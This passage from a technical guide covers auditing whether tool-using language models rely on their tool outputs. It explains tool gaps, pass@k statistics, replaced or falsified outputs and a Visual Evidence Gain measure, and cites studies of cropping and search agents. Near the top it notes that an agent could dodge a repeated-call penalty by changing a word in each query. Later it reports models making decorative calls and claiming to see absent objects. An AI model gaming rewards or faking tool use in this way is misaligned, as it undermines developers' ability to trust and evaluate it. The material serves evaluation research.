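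Call counts also may not distinguish careful models from careless ones. The revised reward in *S1-VL* gives its full tool score for exactly one call, so an auditor should expect a steady average of one call per question from both. Penalties can hide careless tool use too. *Lean4AgenticRL* only subtracts points for repeated calls, so an agent can't earn anything through the check itself, but it could still avoid the penalty by changing a word in each query.

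Developers who reward one of these measures therefore also need to monitor one that they don't reward. Kim and colleagues' tool bonus rewarded the model for making a crop, but they also measured where the crops fell, so they could see that the bonus had not broadened the model's search.

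## Comparing the model with and without its tools

Call logs show how often a model uses its tools, but not whether the tools help it answer. An auditor can test this directly by taking the tools away and counting how many right answers the model loses. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights or internal probabilities, only a way to switch the tools off.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of questions. Keep the weights, sampling settings, length limit and scoring program the same throughout.
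2. Run the model with its tools and the prompt it had in training, and take several attempts at each question.
3. Remove the description of the tools from the prompt, disable the software that runs the calls, and take the same number of attempts again.
4. For each question, record the number of right answers under each condition, the number of calls, and the number of attempts with no readable answer.

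In their audit of six image-cropping models, Wang and colleagues replaced each model's prompt with a short instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. If a model wrote a tool call anyway, the software treated it as ordinary text.

The tool gap is the accuracy with tools minus the accuracy without them. It measures whether the model needs its tools, not whether it uses what they return. A model can read its search results carefully and still have a gap of zero if they only contain what it already knew. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, found many cases like this in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write and run code to answer questions about images. They used a judging model to pick out the attempts in which a tool had supplied new, correct information that the agent then used. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 could answer 59.7% of the questions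 in those attempts, and Thyme could answer 79.4%.

An auditor should report the model's accuracy with tools and without them, as well as the gap between the two, because the gap also grows when the model gets worse at answering without tools.

### Several attempts per question

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a question is correct. Suppose the model makes n attempts, at least k of them, and c are correct. The standard estimate for that question is

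pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low on average. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is 0.45 and the simpler formula gives 0.41.

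The choice of k changes what the tool gap measures. Here are two invented questions:

| Question | Success rate without tools | Success rate with tools | Gap at pass@1 | Gap at pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes remembers the answer | 30% | 60% | +30 points | +0.3 points |
| The model never gets the answer without the tool | 0% | 20% | +20 points | +97 points |

The tool makes the model more reliable on the first question, though 16 attempts from memory would almost certainly include a right answer. On the second, the tool gives the model an answer it could not otherwise reach. Both effects contribute to the gap at pass@1. At pass@16, nearly all of the gap comes from questions like the second, so pass@16 better measures whether tools extend what the model can do.

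Pass@16 is nearly useless on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Most of the image tests below are multiple choice, and the studies that use them report ordinary accuracy.

### Results on the knowledge graph

Sun and Kazakov compared three of their models on 500 test questions, with 16 attempts per question under each condition. They later tested a fourth, the self-distilled model, on a separate set of 200 questions. This model had learned from the successful attempts of an earlier one.

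| Model | Questions | Tool gap at pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-part step reward | 500 | −0.4 points |
| Reward for varied commands, step 100 | 500 | +14.2 points |
| Same reward, held closer to the starting model, step 400 | 500 | +11.4 points |
| Self-distilled | 200 | +11.5 points |

The tools did not measurably help the model trained with the four-part reward, which fits the other evidence that it didn't use the result of its single call. But both models trained with the diversity reward benefited from the graph.

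The self-distilled model's results are the most detailed:

| | With tools | Without tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 38.4% | 26.4% | +12.0 points |
| pass@4 | 44.2% | 32.0% | +12.2 points |
| pass@8 | 46.3% | 34.3% | +12.0 points |
| pass@16 | 48.0% | 36.5% | +11.5 points |

A single attempt with tools succeeded slightly more often than 16 attempts without them. The gap barely changed as the number of attempts grew, whereas it would have shrunk if the graph had only made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer. Sun and Kazakov used less random sampling for this model than for the other three, so the sizes of the gaps are not strictly comparable across models.

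### How uncertain a small gap is

When n and k are both 16, each question simply counts as solved or unsolved. A gap of −0.4 points on 500 questions is therefore a difference of two questions. The uncertainty depends on how many questions the model solved under only one of the two conditions, known as discordant pairs. If the model solved a questions only with tools and b only without them, out of N, then

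gap = (a − b) / N

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N.

Sun and Kazakov do not report a and b. If there were 40 discordant pairs, 19 in favour of the tools and 21 against, the standard error would be 1.26 points and the 95% interval would be the gap plus or minus 2.5 points, or −2.9 to +2.1. The margin would be 1.2 points with 10 discordant pairs and 3.9 points with 100.

The result makes a benefit like those of the other three models very unlikely, though it does not prove that the tools had no effect. The gap of +14.2 points is a net gain of 71 questions. Even if another 40 discordant pairs cancelled out, its interval would run from about +10 to +18. On the smaller set of 200 questions, the same rate of cancelling pairs would give the self-distilled model an interval of about +6 to +17.

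These intervals do not account for differences between training runs. Each gap also describes the model at only one point in training, and the output format of the model with the largest gap broke down soon after.

### Results for image cropping

Wang and colleagues ran their six models on five sets of questions about small details in images. The table shows each tool gap in percentage points and the number of questions in each set.

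| Model | V* (191) | HR-Bench 4K (800) | HR-Bench 8K (800) | VisualProbe (515) | MME-RealWorld-Lite (1,919) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Thyme | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |

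Many of these differences are too small to interpret. In Guo and colleagues' results on similar images, 16.2% of the questions for which DeepEyesV2 called a tool were discordant (answered correctly in only one of the two conditions). At that rate, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points on V*, 2.8 on each HR-Bench set and 1.8 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. None of DeepEyes's results and few of those in the V* column would be distinguishable from zero. Mini-o3's gains on the last two sets would clearly exceed the margin, as would the 3.7 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Mini-o3's developers created VisualProbe, which may favour their model, but Qwen3-VL-8B also gained 11.7 points on it.

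Zhao and colleagues found even smaller gaps for DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV on V* and the two HR-Bench sets. The largest gain was about 3 points, for CodeV on V*, while DeepEyes lost 2 points on the same test. They write that all three models called the tool on more than 94% of questions. This matches their detailed figures for DeepEyes and CodeV, but Pixel Reasoner called it on only 41% to 76%, depending on the test. Its small gap is therefore partly due to questions on which it never cropped. A low call rate cannot explain the result for DeepEyes, which called the tool on practically every question and gained almost nothing.

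### Tool-induced and intrinsic improvement

A model's accuracy with tools can rise during training because it gets better at using them or because it gets better at answering without them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, published in February 2026, separates these two effects by repeating the comparison throughout training. Let A_w(t) be the accuracy with the tool after t training steps, A_wo(t) the accuracy without it, and G(t) the tool gap. Then

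A_w(t) − A_w(0) = [A_wo(t) − A_wo(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)].

The first bracket is the intrinsic improvement, and the second is the tool-induced change. The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, with a cropping tool and rewarded only right answers. They tested both models on six sets of images every 80 updates, over 1,600 updates in total. Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training with such a tool.

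| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Tool gap | −6.4 → +2.0 points | +8.2 → +4.9 points |
| Intrinsic improvement | +15.0 points | +16.3 points |
| Tool-induced change | +8.4 points | −3.3 points |

About a third of Qwen2.5-VL's final improvement was tool-induced, but most of that third only made up for the tool's initial harm. The model started 6.4 points worse with the tool than without it and finished only 2 points better. Qwen3-VL improved both with and without the tool, but more without it, so it came to depend less on cropping.

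The researchers also calculated each effect's share of the total change over training by adding up its size at every test, ignoring its sign. Tool-induced change made up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval roughly 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (roughly 0.10 to 0.31). They conclude that intrinsic change accounts for more than 70% of what the models learned. Qwen3-VL's tool-induced change was negative, so the 0.22 does not mean that better tool use produced 22% of its improvement.

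### An unfamiliar prompt

A model that has always trained with a description of its tools may do badly without one because the prompt is unfamiliar. In that case, the comparison underestimates the model's accuracy without tools and overestimates the gap between its accuracy with and without them.

Results for Thyme suggest that a gap of a few points between the two conditions can depend on the prompt the auditor uses to remove the tool. Wang and colleagues used a short general prompt and found that tools improved Thyme's accuracy by 3.0 points on V*, 3.6 on HR-Bench 4K and 4.8 on HR-Bench 8K. Guo and colleagues told the model not to write code and to reason in text, and found changes of −1.1, −1.5 and +0.2 points on the same benchmarks. Most of the disagreement on HR-Bench 4K comes from the condition without tools, where Thyme scored 74.7% in the first study and 78.5% in the second. Other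 settings may also have differed between the studies.

Leaving the tool description in the prompt while forbidding calls gives a worse baseline for accuracy without tools. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, it lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy before the new training from 53.0% to 40.0%. Using that baseline would have increased the starting gap between accuracy with and without tools from 8 points to 21.

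A model that has not trained with the tool is less familiar with the tool prompt, so the comparison understates the tool's benefit. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL without tool training on V*. The model scored 80.6% when it answered directly and 62.8% in the paper's multi-turn tool format, a drop of 17.8 points. The February study found a drop of only 3.1 points for the same model on the same test. Some tool-induced improvement may therefore come from the model getting used to a particular format.

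The simplest precaution is to try several tool-free prompts on a separate set of questions and keep the most accurate one. A large share of attempts with no readable answer suggests that the prompt, rather than the missing tool, is causing the drop in accuracy.

A check that takes more compute is to train a second model on the same questions without tools. The February study did this for both of its models. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%. The tool-trained models were therefore not at a noticeable disadvantage when they lost their tool, and the intrinsic improvement did not depend on having a tool during training.

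Zhao and colleagues ran the same check on a model they had trained on questions about very small objects. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with its tool and 71.5% without it. A version trained without tools did no better than the 71.5%, scoring 70.6%, so an unfamiliar prompt is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 6 points. At the start of this training, the model had scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it.

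Guo and colleagues used a looser version of this check. They trained a text-only model on questions from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's training data, after rewriting the worked examples to remove the tool calls. It scored 83.2% on V*, while DeepEyesV2 with its tools scored 82.2%. They do not treat the text-only model as a matched control, because the rewriting and filtering changed the training data.

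### Questions the model can answer anyway

Tools cannot improve a model's score on questions it already answers correctly without them, so a test with many such questions leaves little room for improvement. Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points from its tool on V* and 21.3 on VisualProbe, but without the tool it already scored 82.3% on V*, compared with 33.7% on VisualProbe. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model got wrong without the tool gives 31% for V* and 32% for VisualProbe, so the tool was about equally useful on both relative to the room for improvement.

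A better remedy is to report the gap separately for questions that the original model never solves, using a split like Sun and Kazakov's. If a tool had no effect on the 975 questions that their original model solved at least once in ten attempts but added 15.9 points on the other 2,556, the overall gap would be 11.5 points.

Sun and Kazakov report each group's accuracy with tools, but not the gap between accuracy with and without them. The self-distilled model beat the model with the four-part reward by 4.7 points on the first group and 8.6 on the second, which has harder questions. We would expect a larger difference on harder questions if the graph was helping, but the two models also differ in their training. Only a run without tools on each group would isolate the graph's effect.

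Which questions the model "never solves" also depends on the number of attempts. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in ten attempts, so the harder group will contain some questions that the model can answer from memory. The attempts used to sort the questions should be separate from those used to measure the gap. Otherwise, the tools will seem to help on questions that the model got wrong without them only by chance. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time with or without tools, the tools will appear to fix half of its failures.

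Guo and colleagues started from the questions that each agent solved with its tools. For DeepEyesV2, at least one of two alternatives, the same agent without tools or the text-only model, could also solve 93.2% of these questions. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. Having two alternatives makes overlap more likely, but the remaining 6.8% and 4.0% may include lucky answers that the agents would not repeat, so the share of questions that truly required a tool could be higher or lower.

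### Helped and harmed questions

A gap near zero can mean that the tool rarely changes an answer or that it changes many answers in both directions. DeepEyesV2 is an example of the second. On about 28,000 questions for which it called a tool, Guo and colleagues sorted the results like this:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 52.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong without tools | 9.3% | 29.0% |

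The net effect of the tools is −0.1 points, although almost one in five answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Thyme, the tools corrected 4.5% of answers and turned 4.0% from right to wrong.

Publishing this table alongside the gap solves most of the problem. Some of the changes will be due to chance, because the model samples its text at random, and running the condition without tools twice shows roughly how many. If many more changes appear when the model has tools, something about having them is affecting the answers, even when the gap is zero. A purely decorative call should add few changes beyond that baseline.

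The February study breaks the gap down further, according to whether the model actually made a call. Let F be the share of questions that the model gets wrong without tools, and S the share it gets right. When tools are available, it calls them on a fraction u_F of the first group and u_S of the second. Then

G = F [u_F r_c + (1 − u_F) r_n] − S [u_S w_c + (1 − u_S) w_n].

Here r_c and r_n are the rates at which wrong answers become right with and without a tool call, and w_c and w_n are the rates at which right answers become wrong. The no-call rates, r_n and w_n, measure the effect of merely having the tool description in the prompt.

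| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right after a call (r_c) | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Right answers that became wrong after a call (w_c) | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

In both models, training mainly made tool calls less harmful. The repair rates are harder to interpret because the models get fewer questions wrong without the tool as training proceeds, and the questions that remain are harder. The repair rate rose substantially on the questions each model got wrong at the start, but hardly improved on those it still could not answer without the tool.

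The researchers also inspected some of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool available. The model had made a crop in 99 cases. The crop was in the wrong place in 52 of these, and the target was still too hard to make out in another 10. In the other 37, the crop contained enough evidence to answer, but the model still answered incorrectly. Cases like these 37 lower the gap in the same way as a bad crop does, and an auditor looking for unused tool outputs should start with them.

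### Extra turns without the content

A positive gap does not prove that the model used what the tool returned. A call also gives the model another turn, and writing down what to look for and where may help it answer. To measure this, an auditor can add a third condition, in which the model makes its calls as usual but receives an empty placeholder instead of each output. The gap then splits into two parts:

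gap = (accuracy with real outputs − accuracy with empty outputs) + (accuracy with empty outputs − accuracy without tools).

The first part is the contribution of the content the tool returns, and the second is that of everything else about calling a tool. Guo and colleagues collected the data needed for this by deleting the tool outputs from DeepEyesV2's finished attempts and having the model write a new final answer. Two of their tests gave opposite results.

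| Test | Real outputs | Empty outputs | No tools | Gap | Part due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 88.1% | 87.1% | 83.3% | +4.8 points | +1.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 52.2% | 48.0% | 48.6% | +3.6 points | +4.2 |

When the model could call tools but not see the results, most of the gap between its scores with and without tools remained on ChartQA, but the whole gap disappeared on MathVerse, so the results themselves seem to have mattered there. The two gaps are of similar size, so comparing only the scores with and without tools would not have shown this difference. The part of the gap that remains without results can still reflect useful work, because the code that DeepEyesV2 writes for a call may contain much of its reasoning.

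A model that has always received real tool outputs can perform worse with an empty one simply because it is unfamiliar, which would make the content look more important than it is. Shao and colleagues avoided this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL with placeholders instead of crops and another with real crops, using 65,000 worked examples for each. On V*, the version with real crops scored 78.5% and the version without them 78.0%. Across six tests, the version without crops averaged 1.4 points higher.

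Shao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps because of the text of the call, which states where to look and what to find. Their baseline limits that claim. The untrained model averaged 73.9% on the six tests when it answered directly, compared with 71.2% for the version with placeholders and 69.8% for the version with real crops. The experiment is good evidence that the crops contributed little, but both versions show an overall benefit only when compared with the untrained model's poor scores in the tool format.

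## Altering tool outputs to see whether answers depend on them

To test whether a model uses what its tools return, an auditor lets it call a tool as usual, replaces the returned content, and checks whether the answer changes. Removing the tools would show only whether the model needs them. Replacing the content directly applies the definition of consuming a tool output.

The two tests can give opposite results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 language models a web search tool and rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. They separately examined the questions each model could already answer without searching. Searching can hardly raise accuracy on those questions, so the tool gap would be near zero. Yet the models gave the planted answer 56.4% of the time on average, which shows that they still depended on the search results.

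### Three paths to an answer

In their audit of six image-cropping models, Wang and colleagues draw the influences on an answer as a causal graph with three kinds of path:

- Question to answer: the model answers from memory, or from an image it already has.
- Call to output to answer: the tool returns something, and its content changes the answer.
- Call directly to answer: writing the call changes the answer, whatever the tool returns. A model that asks to zoom in on "the green cart" may become surer that the cart is green.

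A tool call can affect the answer directly or through the output it returns. Removing the tool eliminates both effects. Replacing the output keeps the direct effect, so any difference beyond chance between the runs with the original and replaced outputs must come from the output.

The direct path may carry a lot of information. Shao and colleagues took 1,000 worked examples from DeepEyesV2's training data and had another model answer the questions. It got 51.2% right from the question alone and 73.5% when it also saw the original image. It got 73.1% when it saw no image but was given the first passage of reasoning and the cropping code from the worked example. That last figure probably overstates what a tool call conveys, because the model that wrote the reasoning could see the image and may have stated the answer. Shao and colleagues found that the answer almost never appeared in the code,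 but they report no such check for the reasoning.

### The procedure

1. Run the model normally and record its calls, the outputs and its answers.
2. Run it again on the same questions. After each call, replace the content of the output but keep its format, such as the number of search results or the size of the image.
3. Count the answers that changed in each direction, the calls per question, and the attempts that ended without an answer.
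4. Repeat the normal run to see how many answers change by chance.

The auditor also has to choose the replacement.

| Replacement | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | An empty list of results, a black image | Whether the model notices that it received nothing |
| Random but real | A passage about something else, a crop from another part of the image | Whether the model needs relevant content |
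| Plausible but false | Search results that name a former chancellor as the current one | Whether the answer follows the specific content |

The result can depend on which false answer is planted. When Yang and colleagues planted an answer that was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the German chancellor, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time. They repeated an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", 36.9% of the time, and an unrelated value, such as "11", only 12.6% of the time. An auditor who planted only unrelated values might conclude that these models mostly ignore their search results.

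False outputs should also be consistent, because a model could otherwise discover the alteration by calling the tool twice with the same input. In a test described in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), the software stores each altered calculator result and returns it again if the model repeats the calculation.

The altered content has to arrive through the tool, because models may respond differently to the same content from another source. In an arithmetic test, six of the models that Yang and colleagues studied repeated wrong results from a code tool 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the same results were presented as coming from the user.

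An auditor can replace every tool output or only one. Replacing them all keeps the model from finding a replaced fact in another output, but the model's reaction to one bad output can affect everything that follows. If the auditor replaces only one and the answer stays the same, another output may have supplied the same fact.

Replacing outputs in a recorded attempt is simpler than altering them during a live run, but it can leak information about the original outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the model's later reasoning in the recording describes the real images. They therefore altered the images during live runs, so that the model wrote all its later reasoning and calls in response to the altered images.

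The auditor can compare either the final answers or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. Comparing final answers requires only control over the tools. Comparing probabilities also requires access to the model's token scores, but it can detect a shift too small to change the answer.

### Random crops in six models

In tests on V*, Wang and colleagues replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. Each model could make up to 12 calls.

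| Model | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Change | Calls per question | Attempts that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | +0.5 points | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | −1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | −2.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | −48.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | −60.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
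| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | −64.2 | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes's and Thyme's scores hardly changed on the other four question sets either, with differences between −1.6 and +1.3 points. But Thyme's result on V* is weak evidence of how it treats a crop, because it made only about one call for every ten questions, so most questions had no output to replace.

The result for DeepEyes is more informative because it made about one call per question. But the totals could be equal even if some answers changed from right to wrong and as many changed from wrong to right. DeepEyes always chose the most probable next token in these runs, so almost any changed answer would have come from the replaced crop, but Wang and colleagues report only the totals.

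Testing on one set of questions is not enough. Pixel Reasoner, for example, lost about 2 points on V* but 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where its tool gap was also largest.

### Retries and the forced-answer control

The large drops in accuracy come partly from retries. When Mini-o3 was asked what a glove was made of and received an unrelated crop, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, then tried another region. Every later crop was random too, so it had little chance of finding the glove. An attempt that used up its calls without answering counted as wrong.

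Mini-o3 made 2.1 calls per question with real crops and 9.1 with random ones. These retries are evidence that its behaviour depended on what the tool returned, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much useful information the real crops provided.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a forced-answer rule to remove the effect of missing answers. When a model reached the limit, it received a message that it could make no more calls and had to answer immediately. The last column below shows each model's accuracy without tools.

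| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 82.0% |

Forcing an answer recovered about two thirds of the drop for the two Qwen models, but only a fifth for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues say the remaining drop is consistent with the loss of useful visual evidence, though other reactions may contribute. Those other reactions seem to contribute a great deal, because a model that had only lost the benefit of its crops should do about as well as it does with no tool, yet the forced answers were 11 to 46 points less accurate. For Mini-o3, only 5.5 of the remaining 51.2 points match the benefit it normally gets from the tool, and the rest looks like harm from a long series of misleading images.

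The drops recurred across three runs with random crops. Mini-o3 scored between 22.5% and 24.6%, and Qwen3-VL-4B between 38.2% and 46.1%.

Black images affected the models differently. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it apologised for a technical problem with the display and answered from the original image. Mini-o3 scored 13.6% with black images, even lower than with random crops. DeepEyes stayed within half a point of its normal score with random crops, black images and visual noise. When its crop of the glove was pure noise, it wrote that the glove did indeed look like rubber.

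### Visual Evidence Gain

To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues compare how strongly the model favours the right option after a real crop and after a random one. They stop the model's text, add the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability of each option. The probability gap is

g = P(right option) − P(most probable wrong option).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the right option and 0.25 to the most probable wrong one, then g = 0.35. The gap ranges from −1, when all the probability is on one wrong option, to 1, when it is all on the right one.

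They measure the gap before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two rises:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random.

Each value averages the results for three random crops.

On V*, DeepEyes's gap rose by 0.412 on average after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, so

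VEG = 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053.

About 87% of the rise therefore occurred even when the crop was unrelated. Wang and colleagues attribute this part to the direct path from call to answer. Some of it may come from the measurement, because the first reading makes the model answer earlier than it normally would. The subtraction removes this part whatever its cause.

Comparing a model's answers before and after a tool call doesn't separate the effect of the tool's output from that of the reasoning that follows. *TACO* scores a call by whether the answer is better after it than before. This is a reasonable way to value the decision to call a tool, but it doesn't show whether the model used the returned image.

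| Measure on V* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise after a real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Mean VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with VEG larger than 0.1 in either direction | 13% | 34% | 29% |
| Calls made when the gap already exceeded 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
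| Mean VEG of all other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have almost the same mean, but 81% of DeepEyes's calls had practically no effect, compared with 29% of Mini-o3's. An auditor should therefore report the spread of values as well as the mean.

A value near zero can also mean that the model was already confident and correct, which leaves a crop little room to help. Wang and colleagues label these calls saturated, with the threshold set at a gap of 0.95. Nearly two thirds of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were saturated and contributed nothing, but the rest had a mean gain of 0.55. The model called the tool too often but used the crops well when it was unsure. Testing whether an already confident model would notice contrary evidence would require a crop altered to show a different answer, rather than a random crop.

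Saturation doesn't explain DeepEyes's result, because 73.5% of its unsaturated calls also had almost no effect. Poorly aimed crops may explain part of it. A crop that misses the object is no more useful than a random one, so even a model that used it carefully would have a gain near zero. In a separate study by Zhao and colleagues, human annotators judged that 66.3% of DeepEyes's first crops on V* contained the object. The remaining third is too small a share to account for all the calls that had almost no effect.

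For questions without answer options, Wang and colleagues replace g with the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens:

g = (1/L) Σ log P(yₜ | context, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where L is the number of tokens in the reference answer and yₜ is token t. Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring lower simply because they are long. This version could suit search agents, whose answers are usually free text, but it is noisy. On VisualProbe, DeepEyes's median gain was −0.027, while the middle half of its values spanned 0.813. The thresholds for multiple-choice questions don't carry over.

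### Four groups of attempts

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort attempts into four groups, applying the rules in this order:

1. No call: the model never used the tool.
2. Calling without looking: the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
3. Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or it used up its calls.
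4. Calibrated: all other attempts.

| Model, on V* | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Tool gap | Part from calibrated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 points | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

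In the three models that gained from their tools, most of the benefit came from calibrated attempts. In about 58% of the attempts classed as calling without looking, the model had already written its final answer before it cropped, compared with 28% of calibrated attempts. This supports the grouping, because the rules for classifying attempts don't use what the model wrote about its answer.

The shares depend somewhat on the thresholds. When Wang and colleagues varied them, DeepEyes's share of calling without looking stayed between 71.7% and 73.8%, but Mini-o3's ranged from 29.8% to 45.0%.

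The label "calling without looking" is too strong for some of these attempts. VEG is positive only when a crop moves the model towards the right answer. If a crop misleads the model, VEG is negative, and the attempt still goes into this group unless another crop helped. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean VEG was −0.20 in attempts that ended with a wrong answer, so its crops did influence it. To test whether the output mattered at all, an auditor would need the absolute value of VEG.

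An attempt can enter the calibrated group only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer, which makes it less surprising that the benefit is concentrated in that group.

The finding that 19.4% of DeepEyes's attempts had no tool call also conflicts with other figures. If nearly all the other attempts had one call, the average would be about 0.8 calls per question, but Wang and colleagues report 1.0. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepEyes used the tool on every V* question. The grouping may have missed some calls.

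### Crops with and without the target

Random crops don't show how a model responds when the tool returns exactly what it needs. Zhao and colleagues tested this on V* by keeping each attempt up to the first tool call, then returning either a crop centred on the object in question or an image without it (another crop, a grey image or a black image). A judging model classified the next passage of reasoning by whether the tested model claimed to see the object.

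| Model | Denied a visible object | Claimed an absent object: random crop | Grey image | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes claimed to see the object almost every time, while CodeV usually said it didn't, even though CodeV's training rewards crops of the right region. If the auditor had used only crops without the object, CodeV would have looked almost perfect. With equal numbers of crops that do and don't show the object, a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. DeepEyes was right 50.0% of the time and CodeV 55.2%.

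Pixel Reasoner's outputs described absent objects as visible far more often for blank images than for random crops. If the test had used only blank images, the model's answers would have seemed to depend on its crops as little as DeepEyes's do.

CodeV also shows that retries are not always evidence that a model looked at the returned image. In a sample labelled by human annotators, it cropped again in 76.2% of cases where the image showed the wrong region, but it also tended to crop again when the object was clearly visible. Retries are evidence of looking only if they are less common with real outputs than with altered ones, as they were for Mini-o3.

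To check the judging model, four annotators labelled 672 responses without knowing which model had produced them. The judge's labels matched theirs on 95.6% of the responses to replaced images. Its labels were much less reliable on whether a model's own crop showed the object, which is a good reason to use crops whose content the auditor already knows.

This test doesn't measure whether a model uses the crop in its final answer, which it might do even after describing the crop falsely. For DeepEyes, however, neither the description nor the accuracy depended much on what the tool returned, so the test's result is consistent with the random-crop results.

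### Replacing retrieved text

Ma and colleagues give much less detail about their test, which replaced retrieved text with the word "content". DeepResearcher accepted the altered responses and their own agent rejected them. They illustrate this with only one reasoning step from each agent, which shows that the failure can happen. They write that the contrast is consistent across questions, but they give no rate and don't report how often the final answer changed.

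A fuller test would also classify the final answers. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gives search agents either an empty list or a message that the search found nothing reliable, then sorts the attempts into right answers, wrong answers, admissions that the agent doesn't know, and attempts without an answer. For one group of questions, the researchers confirmed that no returned passage contained the right answer, so they attribute any right answer to these questions to memory.

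Results are harder to interpret when the tool returns false passages. In *DeepStress* (2026), search agents that received only incorrect documents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The agents may have ignored the documents, or they may have read them and rightly rejected them. The study recommends also running each model with no search tool and no documents, which identifies the questions it can answer from memory but doesn't show whether it read the documents before answering.

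The model's reasoning and its number of calls can help to separate the two. Nearly every model that Yang and colleagues tested made more calls when the code tool's results were altered than when they were correct, which suggests that the models detected a problem. But detecting a problem didn't always lead to a better answer. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in attempts that ended with the altered result. The models had mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these attempts, and had written the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%.

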